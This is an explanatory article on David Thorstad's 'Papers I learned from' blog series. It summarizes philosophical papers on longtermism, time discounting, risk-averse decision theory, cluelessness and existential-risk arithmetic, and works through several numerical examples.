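# David Thorstad's "Papers I learned from" series on global priorities research

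## What the series is and which papers it covers

"Papers I learned from" is a series of posts on Reflective Altruism, the blog of the philosopher David Thorstad, about academic papers by other people that have shaped his thinking. Most of the papers come from global priorities research, which is academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good with limited resources. Thorstad writes largely for people in and around effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the best ways to help others. The papers so far bear mainly on longtermism, a view that has become prominent in that movement.

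Longtermism is the view that our morally best options are often those with the best long-term consequences. Its defenders usually start by pointing out that, if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Longtermists therefore tend to care a great deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

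They mostly use expected value to compare a small chance of preventing such a loss with a sure benefit today. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 5 lives, while another has 1 chance in 1,000 of saving 10,000 lives and otherwise saves none. The second has an expected value of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 lives, so it ranks above the first even though it will almost certainly save no one.

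### Thorstad and the blog

Thorstad finished a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard in May 2020 and that July became a postdoctoral research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. In August 2023 he moved to Vanderbilt University as an assistant professor and stayed affiliated with the institute as a senior research associate.

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018, brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists, and closed at the end of July 2025. It aimed partly to interest other academics in questions about doing good that few of them were then studying, so it ran workshops, fellowships and a working paper series that took papers from outside scholars as well as staff. Much of the criticism of longtermism that Thorstad draws on appeared in that series.

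Thorstad started the blog in December 2022, while he was still in Oxford, and first called it Ineffective Altruism Blog. One early reader complained that the name did not fit because the posts seemed to share so many of the movement's views. In his launch post, *New blog*, Thorstad wrote that he would count himself successful if some posts helped others "to do good better". By the end of 2024, he had finished moving the blog to its present name and address. On the funding platform Manifund, he asked for $1,000 to cover two years of web hosting and similar costs, with no salary.

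Thorstad's own views are fairly close to those he criticizes. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) recalled that when he came to Oxford in 2020, it was widely thought that consequentialism, totalism and fanaticism together led almost inevitably to longtermism. Consequentialism holds that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes, totalism that the value of an outcome is the total well-being in it, and fanaticism that a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh a modest good that is certain. He has tried to show how someone who likes much of this package may still not be convinced of longtermism.

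### The instalments

"Papers I learned from" discusses papers that informed Thorstad's thinking and what might follow from them. The blog had a series called "Academic papers" from the start, but it opened with Thorstad's own paper on whether high levels of existential risk make it more valuable to reduce that risk. Other early series discussed other people's work, but each focused on a single book. For example, one covered academic reviews of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and another covered the essays in a volume critical of effective altruism.

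On Manifund, Thorstad announced a new series on "academic papers by other authors that I have learned from". It was one of four series he planned to focus on, and the others covered the hypothesis of runaway machine intelligence, exaggerated estimates of existential risk, and how effective altruists form their beliefs. On 15 December 2024, he included it among five series he had started since the previous December and listed three instalments. He gave the papers' authors and subjects but not their titles, though the papers are easy to identify.

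Part 1 is about time discounting, which means giving benefits less weight the later they come. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends what he calls Robust Temporalism, the claim that nearness in time alone always strengthens certain moral duties, including the duty to save. Lloyd admits that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss this view out of hand, but he replies that it is plausible on its face and resembles what most people accept about special obligations, such as that parents have stronger duties to their own children than to strangers.

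How serious a problem this is for longtermism depends on how fast the duty weakens, and the claim doesn't include a rate. At a hypothetical rate of 1 per cent a year, a life saved 500 years from now would count for less than a hundredth of a life saved today. At a thousandth of that rate, the two would count almost equally.

Part 2 turns from the value of future lives to the choice between gambles. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Richard Pettigrew grants longtermists their values but argues that a suitably risk-averse decision theory would not recommend their projects, and would sometimes favour hastening extinction. An earlier version, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (January 2022), was already circulating when Thorstad wrote his own papers on the subject.

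In Part 3, Thorstad let Kowalczyk and Venkatesh present their reply, *Risk, non-identity, and extinction* (2024), in their own words. They first deny that someone acting for others must consider those people's attitudes to risk at all. They then use a version of the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect which people will come to exist. Those choices also affect which attitudes to risk future people will have, so, they argue, there is no settled group whose caution we could defer to. Their last objection, which holds even if the other two fail, is that someone very averse to risk could work directly on the dangers humanity will face and need not prevent them by ending humanity.

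With an argument and its rebuttal side by side in the series, a place in it cannot mean that Thorstad accepts a paper's conclusion.

| Part | Paper by | First published in | Author's tie to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lloyd | The institute's working paper series, September 2021 | Outside contributor |
| 2 | Pettigrew | *The Monist*, 2024, after earlier working versions | Outside contributor |
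| 3 | Kowalczyk and Venkatesh | *The Monist*, 2024 | Not on the institute's publication list |

At the end of 2024 Thorstad had also tentatively arranged a guest post by Dmitri Gallow on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power. Gallow had circulated a draft on the subject, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. An unofficial account was still cross-posting the blog to the EA Forum on 26 December 2025 (EA Forum, 2025), so there may well be instalments after the third.

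### How Thorstad uses other people's objections

Thorstad had been gathering papers of this kind before the series began. His *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) opens by surveying the ways philosophers, including Lloyd and Pettigrew, have resisted the claim that reducing existential risk has enormous value.

He starts with population ethics. Jan Narveson and Johann Frick have defended forms of neutrality, roughly the idea that adding happy people to the world does not in itself make it better. If they are right, the size of the future population is a much weaker reason to prevent extinction.

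Thorstad next turns to objections from decision theory. Besides Pettigrew on risk aversion, he cites Lara Buchak on ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to take gambles whose probabilities are unclear. He also cites Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, who hold that tiny probabilities of huge value should not determine what one does.

Another group of papers is about duty. Even if preventing extinction would be best, we might not be obliged to do it. Emma Curran and Karri Heikkinen question aggregation, the adding up of benefits or claims across people so that many small ones can outweigh a few large ones. Charlotte Unruh appeals to personal prerogatives, the permission to give one's own life and projects some extra weight. Thorstad adds objections based on rights. He ends with work by Lloyd and Andreas Mogensen on discounting, and by Chiara Cordelli on duties of repair, which might take precedence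 over promoting welfare in the far future.

Mogensen was on the staff of the Global Priorities Institute. Pettigrew, Buchak, Curran, Heikkinen and Lloyd were outsiders, but the institute's publication list includes work by all five. The institute did much to develop longtermism, and it also published critics of the view.

Thorstad neither adopts nor refutes these objections, but he says that most of them face a difficulty of scale. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that saving a life from malaria with bed nets costs about $5,000, some 35,000 times as much. Even if an argument for discounting persuaded us to give a future life one hundredth of the weight of a present one, asteroid detection would cost the equivalent of $14 per life, still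 far less than bed nets. Thorstad thinks that neutrality may avoid this difficulty, but that many of the other objections would be stronger if someone also checked the longtermists' arithmetic.

Thorstad grants the longtermist a broadly totalist and consequentialist ethics, partly out of charity and partly to keep his argument separate from the others. He disputes the numbers instead.

Nick Bostrom calculates that if Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, then lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation. This reduction applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once in the whole billion years. With a constant risk r in each century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. A billion years is ten million centuries, so r must be below about two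 in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent. On Thorstad's reading, Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction may therefore require the risk per century to fall about a hundred-thousandfold, and people alive today have little control over most of those centuries.

Thorstad's second correction concerns background risk, the danger from everything that a given programme does not address. He uses the example of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's cost estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the present risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent of its level. They assumed that without such a catastrophe ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. But if something else is likely to kill everyone in a few centuries, preventing a pandemic saves only those few centuries.

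The total risk in each century is r, and b is the biological part of it. A century with ten billion people contains 10¹² life-years, so a programme that lowers b by 1 per cent in every century adds about 10¹² × 0.01b / r² life-years in expectation. If the programme works only in the present century, which Thorstad considers more realistic, the gain falls to 10¹² × 0.01b / r. For one of the three estimates of b that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, the cost per life-year is as follows.

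| Programme lowers biological risk in | Original estimate | Total risk 1% a century | Total risk 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every century | $18–50 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| This century only | – | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year. Background risk alone doesn't change the comparison with this benchmark for someone who puts total risk at 1 per cent a century. It does weaken the case for pessimists, who usually press hardest for work on existential risk. Restricting the effect to the present century weakens the case for both groups.

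Thorstad draws on demography for his third correction, which concerns the size of the future population. MacAskill pictured five million future groups of ten billion people each. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only twenty to thirty billion more people, or two or three such groups, will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman.

After corrections of this size, a moderate discount or moderate risk aversion could be enough to make present needs the priority. Thorstad uses the papers in his survey to support this point.

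An obvious reply appeals to expected value. If MacAskill's population figure has just a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, it still contributes 5 × 10¹³ expected lives, more than a thousand times the whole Geruso and Spears projection. Even a small chance that the Time of Perils Hypothesis is true matters in the same way. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, which would mostly remove the objection from background risk. Thorstad largely leaves the hypothesis out of this paper, having argued against it elsewhere. A longtermist who gives even modest probabilities to these hopeful possibilities can accept every formula above and keep most of the original conclusion.

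Thorstad wrote on the EA Forum, about this sort of reply, that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters and that the interesting disagreements are about which probabilities, values and decision theories to use. He does not state his own probability for the Time of Perils Hypothesis in his papers, because their arguments would not support a precise figure and philosophers dislike being told what to think.

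Thorstad would sometimes prefer to claim even less than he does in print. In the draft he submitted to *Ethics*, he said only that, under many assumptions, the corrected value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". A referee found this too weak, so Thorstad changed it to say that under many assumptions short-term projects are more valuable, even in models that leading effective altruists had proposed.

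## Papers on cluelessness and decision theory

Thorstad mostly disputes the longtermists' numbers rather than their decision theory. Parts 2 and 3 of the series instead take the enormous numbers as given and discuss what a risk-averse person should do about them.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that ranking outcomes by their goodness does not tell a consequentialist how to choose when it is uncertain which outcome an act will bring. Longtermists choose by expected value. Pettigrew replies that rational people may give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes, and that consequentialists may too.

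His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see either 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

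To make sense of such choices, Pettigrew uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. List an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then

REU = u₁ + R(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + R(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The worst outcome counts in full, because you are certain to do at least that well. Each step up from it is weighted by R(x), where x is the probability of reaching that step and R represents your attitude to risk. R rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If R(x) = xᵏ with k above 1, you are risk-averse, and possible improvements count for less than their probability.

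A fair gamble between 0 and 100 has a risk-weighted value of 0 + R(½) × 100. This is 50 for a risk-neutral person and ¼ × 100 = 25 for someone who squares the probability of the better outcome. The second person would give up the gamble for any sure amount above 25. Sheila needs far less caution than that for the safe reserve to be the better choice, since any k above about 1.03 is enough.

In Pettigrew's example, Sheila enjoys the hundredth bird no less than the first, so diminishing enjoyment doesn't explain her choice. He also points to a more general reason for thinking that it can't fully explain such choices. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a set of choices between gambles that many people find natural, but that don't fit expected utility theory, whatever values we assign to the prizes.

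### From caution to extinction

Pettigrew then imagines a donor with a large sum of money who can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of extinction, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
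|---|---|---|
| Long and happy (ten billion people for a billion years) | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling (long and mediocre, or shorter and happier) | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. A gift to the Happy Future Fund therefore adds a hundred times as much to the chance of the long happy future as to the chance of the long miserable one. In expectation, the gift is worth about a billion happy life-years. Saving a hundred young children with the same money would add about 7,000 life-years.

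A donor with k = 1.5 values a fair gamble between 0 and 100 at about 35. The long happy future is so improbable that this donor counts any increase in its chance at only 0.5% of its expected value, but counts an increase in the chance of the worst outcome at 1.5 times its expected value. A gift to the Happy Future Fund then gains about 5 million units from the long happy future and about 1.5 million from the middling future, but loses about 15 million from the long miserable future. This gift is therefore worse than doing nothing, while a gift to the Quiet End Foundation is better than doing nothing. On these figures, the ranking flips once k passes about 1.41, which is not an extreme degree of caution.

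Saving the children adds some thousands of life-years however the future turns out, so it raises the risk-weighted value by that amount for any k. A cautious donor who would never support the Quiet End Foundation would therefore still have a reason to prefer saving the children to supporting the Happy Future Fund.

One reason preventing extinction makes a miserable future more likely is that people can't suffer for a billion years unless humanity survives. In the January 2022 version of his paper, Pettigrew added that protective work can itself create dangers. For example, virologists who engineer more dangerous viruses to prepare for them may give a weapon to someone who wants to hold whole societies to ransom. In that version, the fund added only three times as much to the chance of the happy future as to the chance of the miserable one. The later version reaches the same conclusion with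 a ratio of a hundred to one, which is much more favorable to longtermists.

Pettigrew finds that for k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation beats the Happy Future Fund whatever the initial probability of extinction. He also considers the view that art, science and other achievements add value to a flourishing future beyond its pleasures. At k = 1.5, these goods would have to make the long happy future somewhat more than 2.5 times as valuable to change the ranking. At k = 1.6, even making it eight times as valuable would not be enough.

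The result is less stable if both charities also spend money on improving whatever future there is. The Happy Future Fund soon overtakes its rival for a donor with k = 1.5 as spending shifts towards such work, though the shift would have to be very large for a donor with k = 2.

The probability of the long miserable future matters more than any of this. When Pettigrew posted the paper on the EA Forum, one commenter found even 1 in 10 million too high. The commenter thought that people would kill themselves rather than endure such lives, and that rulers powerful enough to prevent suicide could just as easily make their subjects happy. Pettigrew answered that people often go on living lives that are not worth living, out of hope, instinct or a sense of obligation. He accepted that the result is sensitive to this probability, but said that the more risk-averse donors are, the lower the probability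 of misery needed to favour extinction.

In Pettigrew's own model, that trade-off soon reaches its limit. A gift to the Happy Future Fund moves a probability of 1 in 100,000 from extinction to the middling future, which is worth about a million life-years in expectation. If the long miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the gift raises that probability so little that the expected loss is only about 10,000 life-years. A donor would then need a k of more than 450 to prefer extinction, and someone that cautious would value a 99 per cent chance of gaining 100 at about 1. Similarly, if both long futures are a hundredth of the size that Pettigrew supposes, a donor with k = 1.5 prefers the Happy Future Fund to doing nothing. Thorstad's corrections to the size of the future would therefore weaken Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction as well as the longtermists' case for preventing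 it.

### Whose caution counts

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a story about eight hikers roped together. The leader must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section where her fall would badly injure them all. The hikers agree on how likely and how good or bad each outcome is, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a choice might seriously harm people, the views of the more cautious among them should get extra weight.

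Buchak had proposed a stricter rule, that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would not want it taken. He also thinks it is acceptable for a government to build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens are too cautious to want them. He would take a weighted average of people's risk functions, with more weight on the cautious ones. Most people today are risk-averse, and he expects most future people to be too, so the average might well be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation whatever the donor's own attitude.

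People in a long happy future, free from scarcity, might evolve to be bolder. Pettigrew replies that these people are the lucky ones, who are not harmed by the choice. If the people in the miserable future are cautious, he thinks their preferences should count for even more.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject this whole step in Part 3. Like an earlier commenter on the EA Forum, they doubt that we must consult other people's attitudes to risk at all. The commenter asked why a committed utilitarian, who wouldn't defer to a friend's different moral theory, should defer to the friend's caution. Pettigrew answered that attitudes to risk are more like preferences than beliefs about moral facts, but he admitted that he couldn't see how to settle the matter.

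Mogensen (2024) raises a further difficulty in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. A rule for adding up people's interests might respect their attitudes to risk well enough when the same people will exist whatever we do. Mogensen argues that no known rule of this kind also gives acceptable results when our choices change how many people there will be. Choices about extinction do change this, so the example of the hikers, whose leader knows who is in the group, may be a poor guide to such choices.

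Another objection is that Pettigrew's method can override a unanimous preference. Suppose Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with k = 1.4. The first policy gives Ann a coin toss between 12 and −8 and gives Bob 0. The second gives Bob the coin toss and gives Ann 1. Ann prefers the first policy because the toss is worth 2 to her. Bob also prefers it because the toss is worth about −0.4 to him, which is less than 0. But the second policy gives a higher total however the coin lands, so anyone who ranks outcomes by total well-being will choose it. Pettigrew infers that the problem comes from allowing people to have different attitudes to risk, and that longtermists who maximize expected total well-being face it too. A philosopher on the forum disagreed that differing attitudes are the cause, because similar cases arise when everyone is equally risk-averse.

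Buchak draws a different lesson from her theory. According to Pettigrew's account of her 2019 lecture, she thinks we should prioritize averting extinction over improving people's health today, but prioritize health today over improving the chances of a wonderful distant future. If we are risk-averse, we should guard against the worst case, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether the worst case is extinction or a long, miserable future.

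### Doubts about the decision theory

Some critics would rather reject Buchak's theory than accept its implications. One well-known worry concerns sequences of choices. Suppose Sheila has a second trip to plan. She is sure to see 49 new species at one reserve, while at the other she will see 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. If she chooses the sure option on both trips, she sees 98 species. If she takes both gambles, she sees exactly 100 whether or not the migration has started.

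Pettigrew doesn't think this is fatal to Buchak's theory. If Sheila knows she will face both choices, she can see that gambling on the first trip will lead her to take the opposite gamble on the second. She is then in effect choosing between a sure 98 and a sure 100, and the theory favours the 100. If she doesn't know, she may end up with the worse pair, but people who maximize expected utility can also accept bets that together are certain to lose money when new evidence changes their beliefs between one bet and the next. The reply is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out people who make many risky choices and can't foresee them all.

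The forum objection that seems hardest to answer concerned the motivation for Buchak's theory. Much of the theory's appeal is that it makes sense of ordinary caution. But the commenter said that ordinary cautious people would think it insane to end the world over a 1 in 10 million risk of a dystopia when a wonderful future was far more likely. Pettigrew agreed that many people would react that way, but replied that expected utility theory is just as counterintuitive when it favours a 1 in 10¹⁴ increase in the chance of a billion-year future over saving a million lives now. The commenter answered that people have other reasons for accepting expected utility theory, so a counterintuitive result counts more heavily against Buchak's theory. Pettigrew said that Buchak also has an argument that doesn't rest on intuitions about cases, but he didn't explain it there.

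Pettigrew does not tell anyone to hasten extinction. Many readers will take his result to prove that the longtermist's values or consequentialism must be wrong, and he says he is agnostic about which lesson to draw. In the earlier version, he could not find a flaw in his argument but remained "hopeful" that it had one. His more modest claim is that the argument casts doubt on the longtermists' own because the two are so similar in form. Thorstad described the paper as drawing "a surprising consequence for longtermism" from some leading approaches to risk-averse choice.

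### Mogensen on cluelessness

Sheila and the donor at least know the probabilities, whereas Thorstad is unwilling to put a precise probability on the Time of Perils Hypothesis. In "Maximal Cluelessness", Andreas Mogensen uses that sort of reluctance to make an argument about charity in general. The paper is not one of the three instalments Thorstad listed in 2024. But Mogensen has written with Thorstad about decisions under deep uncertainty, and Thorstad discussed cluelessness on the blog when writing about Regina Rini's review of *What We Owe the Future*.

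Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging an act's overall effects, because its indirect effects are large and hard to foresee. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Effective altruists think the nets obviously do more good, and they are surely right if we count only the direct effects.

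However, a child who survives malaria may have children and grandchildren, and will affect a country's economy and politics for decades. Parents may also have fewer children once they expect more of them to live. A larger population might bring more new ideas, or more pollution and factory farming. These effects could go on for centuries, so together they may well be larger than the direct benefit, and a longtermist can hardly ignore them.

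Long-run effects may cancel out when they are purely accidental. A saved child's descendant might turn out to be a tyrant, for example, but an equally good descendant is just as likely. This reasoning is less convincing when there are real reasons on both sides and we don't know how to weigh them. If we were exactly indifferent between the two charities, an extra dollar for one should settle the choice, but it doesn't seem to.

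Mogensen therefore represents our state of mind with imprecise probabilities, which use a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function in the set is a way of weighing the evidence that we can't rule out. An act then has a different expected value on each function, so we need a new rule for choosing. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set.

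Here is an invented case with two charities and a set of just two functions.

| | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probability function | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Second probability function | 5 | 10 | −5 |

Neither charity is better on both functions, so the rule permits a gift to either, even though A's lead on one function is twice its deficit on the other. If A improved by 1 on both functions, it would lead by 11 on one and trail by 4 on the other, and the donor could still choose B. The rule would require choosing A only if A improved by more than 5 on both.

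If the indirect effects of bed nets and of granted wishes are as obscure as Mogensen thinks, some functions in the set will favour the nets and others the wishes, and the direct benefits are too small to change this. A donor may then give to either charity, and the standard rankings lose their support as claims about what we ought to do. This doesn't make the two charities equally good. Nor does it make every option permissible, since the rule still forbids an option that some alternative beats on every function.

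The argument can also apply to projects to prevent extinction. In Pettigrew's model, swapping the probabilities of the happy and miserable long futures makes the Happy Future Fund worse than doing nothing, even for a risk-neutral donor. Anyone who can't rule out such a probability function is no longer required to support the fund. The argument doesn't affect donors who can rule it out, so its reach largely depends on how wide the set of probability functions should be.

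One way to resist the conclusion is to change the decision rule. A donor who chose the option with the best worst case would pick B in the table, because its lowest expected value is 10 and A's is 5. A donor who weighted the two functions equally would pick A, by 12.5 to 10. But the first rule would often favour whichever charity avoids the most alarming scenario, which needn't be the one that effective altruists recommend, and equal weights assume the precision that Mogensen says we lack.

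I think many longtermists would say the better reply is that the set should be narrower. We constantly act on rough guesses about things we can't measure, and someone forced to bet on whether bed nets make the distant future better or worse would have to bet at some odds. Mogensen can answer that being forced to name odds doesn't show that the evidence supports them. This seems to be the central disagreement, and we can't settle it with the invented numbers.

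In a short critique from August 2024, Jim Buhler complained that Mogensen is, if anything, too moderate. The paper leaves out what other civilizations might do with the parts of space that humanity never reaches. If those civilizations would use that space better than we would, human survival could be a net loss. The paper also leaves out considerations nobody has thought of yet, which might overturn everything we now believe about the long run. Buhler thinks these omissions make it easier for sceptics to claim that our probabilities are not so imprecise.

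For someone who already accepts Mogensen's set, the additions don't affect the choice between funding bed nets and granting wishes, since the rule permits both whenever two functions disagree about which is better. The additions matter more for projects that seemed better on every function, and work to prevent extinction is the obvious candidate.

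## Papers on longtermism and existential risk

Pettigrew and Mogensen make arguments about how to choose under uncertainty, and both allow that we may owe as much to people in the year 3000 as to people alive now. Lloyd, whose paper opened the series, thinks we owe those future people less even when nothing is uncertain.

### Weaker duties to later people

Lloyd's claim is about duties, so he can accept that later lives are just as valuable. Suppose you have one dose of a drug. You can give it to a patient today, or seal it in a vault where it will certainly save someone 500 years from now. On Lloyd's view, you can agree that the two rescues would be equally good and still think you have a stronger duty to today's patient. Longtermists can accept this if they only make claims about which outcomes are best, but it is a problem for them if they also claim that we ought to bring those outcomes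 about.

Many people would probably save today's patient, but they may be influenced by doubts that the example rules out. The vault might be robbed, for instance, and doctors 500 years from now will presumably have better drugs. A critic can say that our intuition comes entirely from such doubts and not from time itself. Lloyd's comparison with special obligations helps him here, since hardly anyone thinks that a mother's stronger duty to her own child rests on an estimate of probabilities.

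While planning the series in 2023, Thorstad described Lloyd's paper as defending "the moral permissibility of a nonzero rate of pure time preference". Pure time preference means discounting well-being solely because of when it occurs. This claim is weaker than Lloyd's thesis that nearness always strengthens the duty to save, because if discounting is only permissible, a donor who doesn't discount does nothing wrong.

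The best-known objection to discounting is that it gives absurd results over long periods. Derek Parfit pointed out that, at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He allowed that we may favour people to whom we have special ties, but thought this preference should level off well before distant people count for nothing. He also denied that it excuses gravely harming them.

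In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) defends a view he calls discounting for kinship against Parfit. On this view, a generation may favour the generations closest to it, much as people favour their relatives. Mogensen finds several apparent limitations in the view but thinks they largely disappear when a decision concerns the whole global community, as with climate change. A government weighing its citizens' grandchildren against foreigners alive today can't rank them by date alone, because the people born later may be closer kin. When humanity as a whole decides about the climate, we are separated from the people affected mainly by the number of generations in between. Preventing extinction is also a global project, so the argument seems to apply there too.

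If the discount levels off, as Parfit wanted, a different problem appears, because preferences can reverse as time passes. Suppose a duty has half its strength at a distance of 10 years, one eleventh at 100 years and one twelfth at 110. A government can fund either a clinic that will save 10 people in 100 years or one that will save 15 people in 110 years. Today it should prefer the second clinic, because 15/12 is more than 10/11. But a century from now, the first group will be in immediate danger and the second group's danger will be 10 years away. The government should then prefer the first clinic, because 10 is more than 15/2, and will regret its earlier choice.

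A constant discount rate avoids such reversals, but it is again open to Parfit's objection about a billion deaths. A defender of Lloyd might accept the reversals and say that special obligations often change in this way. A man who becomes a father acquires new duties, and nobody accuses him of inconsistency. That seems right for fathers, but the reversals are harder to defend when a government can foresee that it will change its mind.

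The other difficulty, which Thorstad points out, is scale. At a discount of 1 per cent a year, a life must be about 1,050 years away before the discount cancels the 35,000-fold cost advantage of asteroid detection over bed nets. At 0.001 per cent, it must be about a million years away. Lloyd therefore needs a fairly steep rate if his view is to prioritise present people over the projects of a longtermist who is mainly thinking about the next few centuries.

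Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, likewise finds temporal discounting either unwarranted or too weak to block the argument for longtermism. He proposes that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful. This reason needn't grow stronger with every century, so it avoids the puzzles about discount rates. But it also leaves much of the case for longtermism in place, and Riedener thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

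### When later events cancel what we do

A constant discount has the same mathematical effect as a constant danger. If a duty weakens at a rate δ per year, its strength after t years is about e⁻ᵟᵗ. If each year brings a probability r of an event that wipes out the effect of our act, the chance that the effect lasts t years is about e⁻ʳᵗ. So someone who rejects any discount still has to ask how large r is.

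In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney builds two models to examine this question. The paper isn't among the instalments Thorstad listed in 2024, but it is directly relevant to his objection from background risk. It is also relevant to his worry in *The scope of longtermism* that the chance of affecting the future may shrink faster than the size of the possible effects grows.

In Tarsney's main example, a donor tries to raise the chance that an intelligent civilization exists a thousand years from now. Later events could make it irrelevant whether the donor succeeded. An asteroid might destroy the civilization anyway, or, if the donor fails and humanity dies out, another intelligent species might evolve and take our place. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events, because they come from outside and leave the world in the same state whatever the donor did.

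The expected value of the gift is then

EV = p × ∫ v(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt

Here p is how much the gift raises the chance of survival, v(t) is the value that civilization produces in year t, and the integral adds up that value from the present to some very distant end.

The two models differ in v(t). In the steady-state model, people stay on Earth and v(t) never changes, so the integral is about v/r. In the cubic growth model, people spread through space at a constant speed. The number of stars they reach grows with the volume of a sphere, and so with the cube of time. The main part of the integral is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so a tenfold fall in r makes the gift about ten thousand times as valuable. The speed of travel, the date of departure and the value produced around each star also matter, but r has the largest effect.

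At Thorstad's benchmark of $100 per life-year, the best health charities would turn a gift of $1 million into 10,000 life-years. Tarsney assumes, to be deliberately cautious, that spending the same sum on preventing catastrophe raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. In the steady-state model, with ten billion people on Earth, that spending is worth 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁰ / r life-years, which reaches 10,000 only when r is 2 in 100 million or less. Tarsney's own threshold for this model is of the same order. His threshold for the cubic growth model is much easier to meet, at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. The table uses these round figures.

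| Yearly chance of a nullifying event | Chance per century | Gift's value if people stay on Earth | Gift's value if they spread through space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 0.1 life-years | Less than 1 life-year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2 life-years | About 10,000 life-years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 20 life-years | About 100 million life-years |
| 1 in 50 million | 0.0002% | 10,000 life-years | Far more |

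The top row roughly matches the view of a pessimist who expects this century's risk of 15 to 20 per cent to continue forever. In that row, the bed nets are easily the better choice in both models. A discount of 0.001 per cent a year would have the same effect as the third row, even if the future were perfectly safe. It would make the gift the worse choice if people stay on Earth, but would barely matter if they spread through space.

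Longtermists can reply that r should fall. An asteroid or an epidemic might kill everyone on one planet, but it could hardly kill everyone on ten thousand planets, and we can learn little from today's dangers about what could. This is plausible but not obvious, because some dangers, such as a war between settlements or a weapon that travels as fast as the settlers, could spread with them.

The longtermist may not need to win that argument, because uncertainty about r also helps their case. Suppose you think r is almost certainly 1 in 500, but you leave a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will settle the stars and r will be only 1 in 100,000. That possibility alone contributes 100 million / 10,000 = 10,000 life-years, as much as the bed nets. You would then be choosing the gift because of a future you think almost certainly won't happen, and even in that future your gift has only a 2 in 100 trillion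 chance of making the difference.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximizes expected value and doesn't mind relying on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. For everyone else, the case may depend on empirical claims like the one about r.

The 2 in 100 trillion probability in the example is small mainly because $1 million is small compared with everything humanity could spend on its safety. If enough donors gave, their gifts could together make a substantial difference, much as voters who each have a negligible effect can together decide an election. But no number of donors can raise the example's other small probability, the 1 in 10,000 chance that the universe is so hospitable. Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities therefore has a stronger objection to that one.

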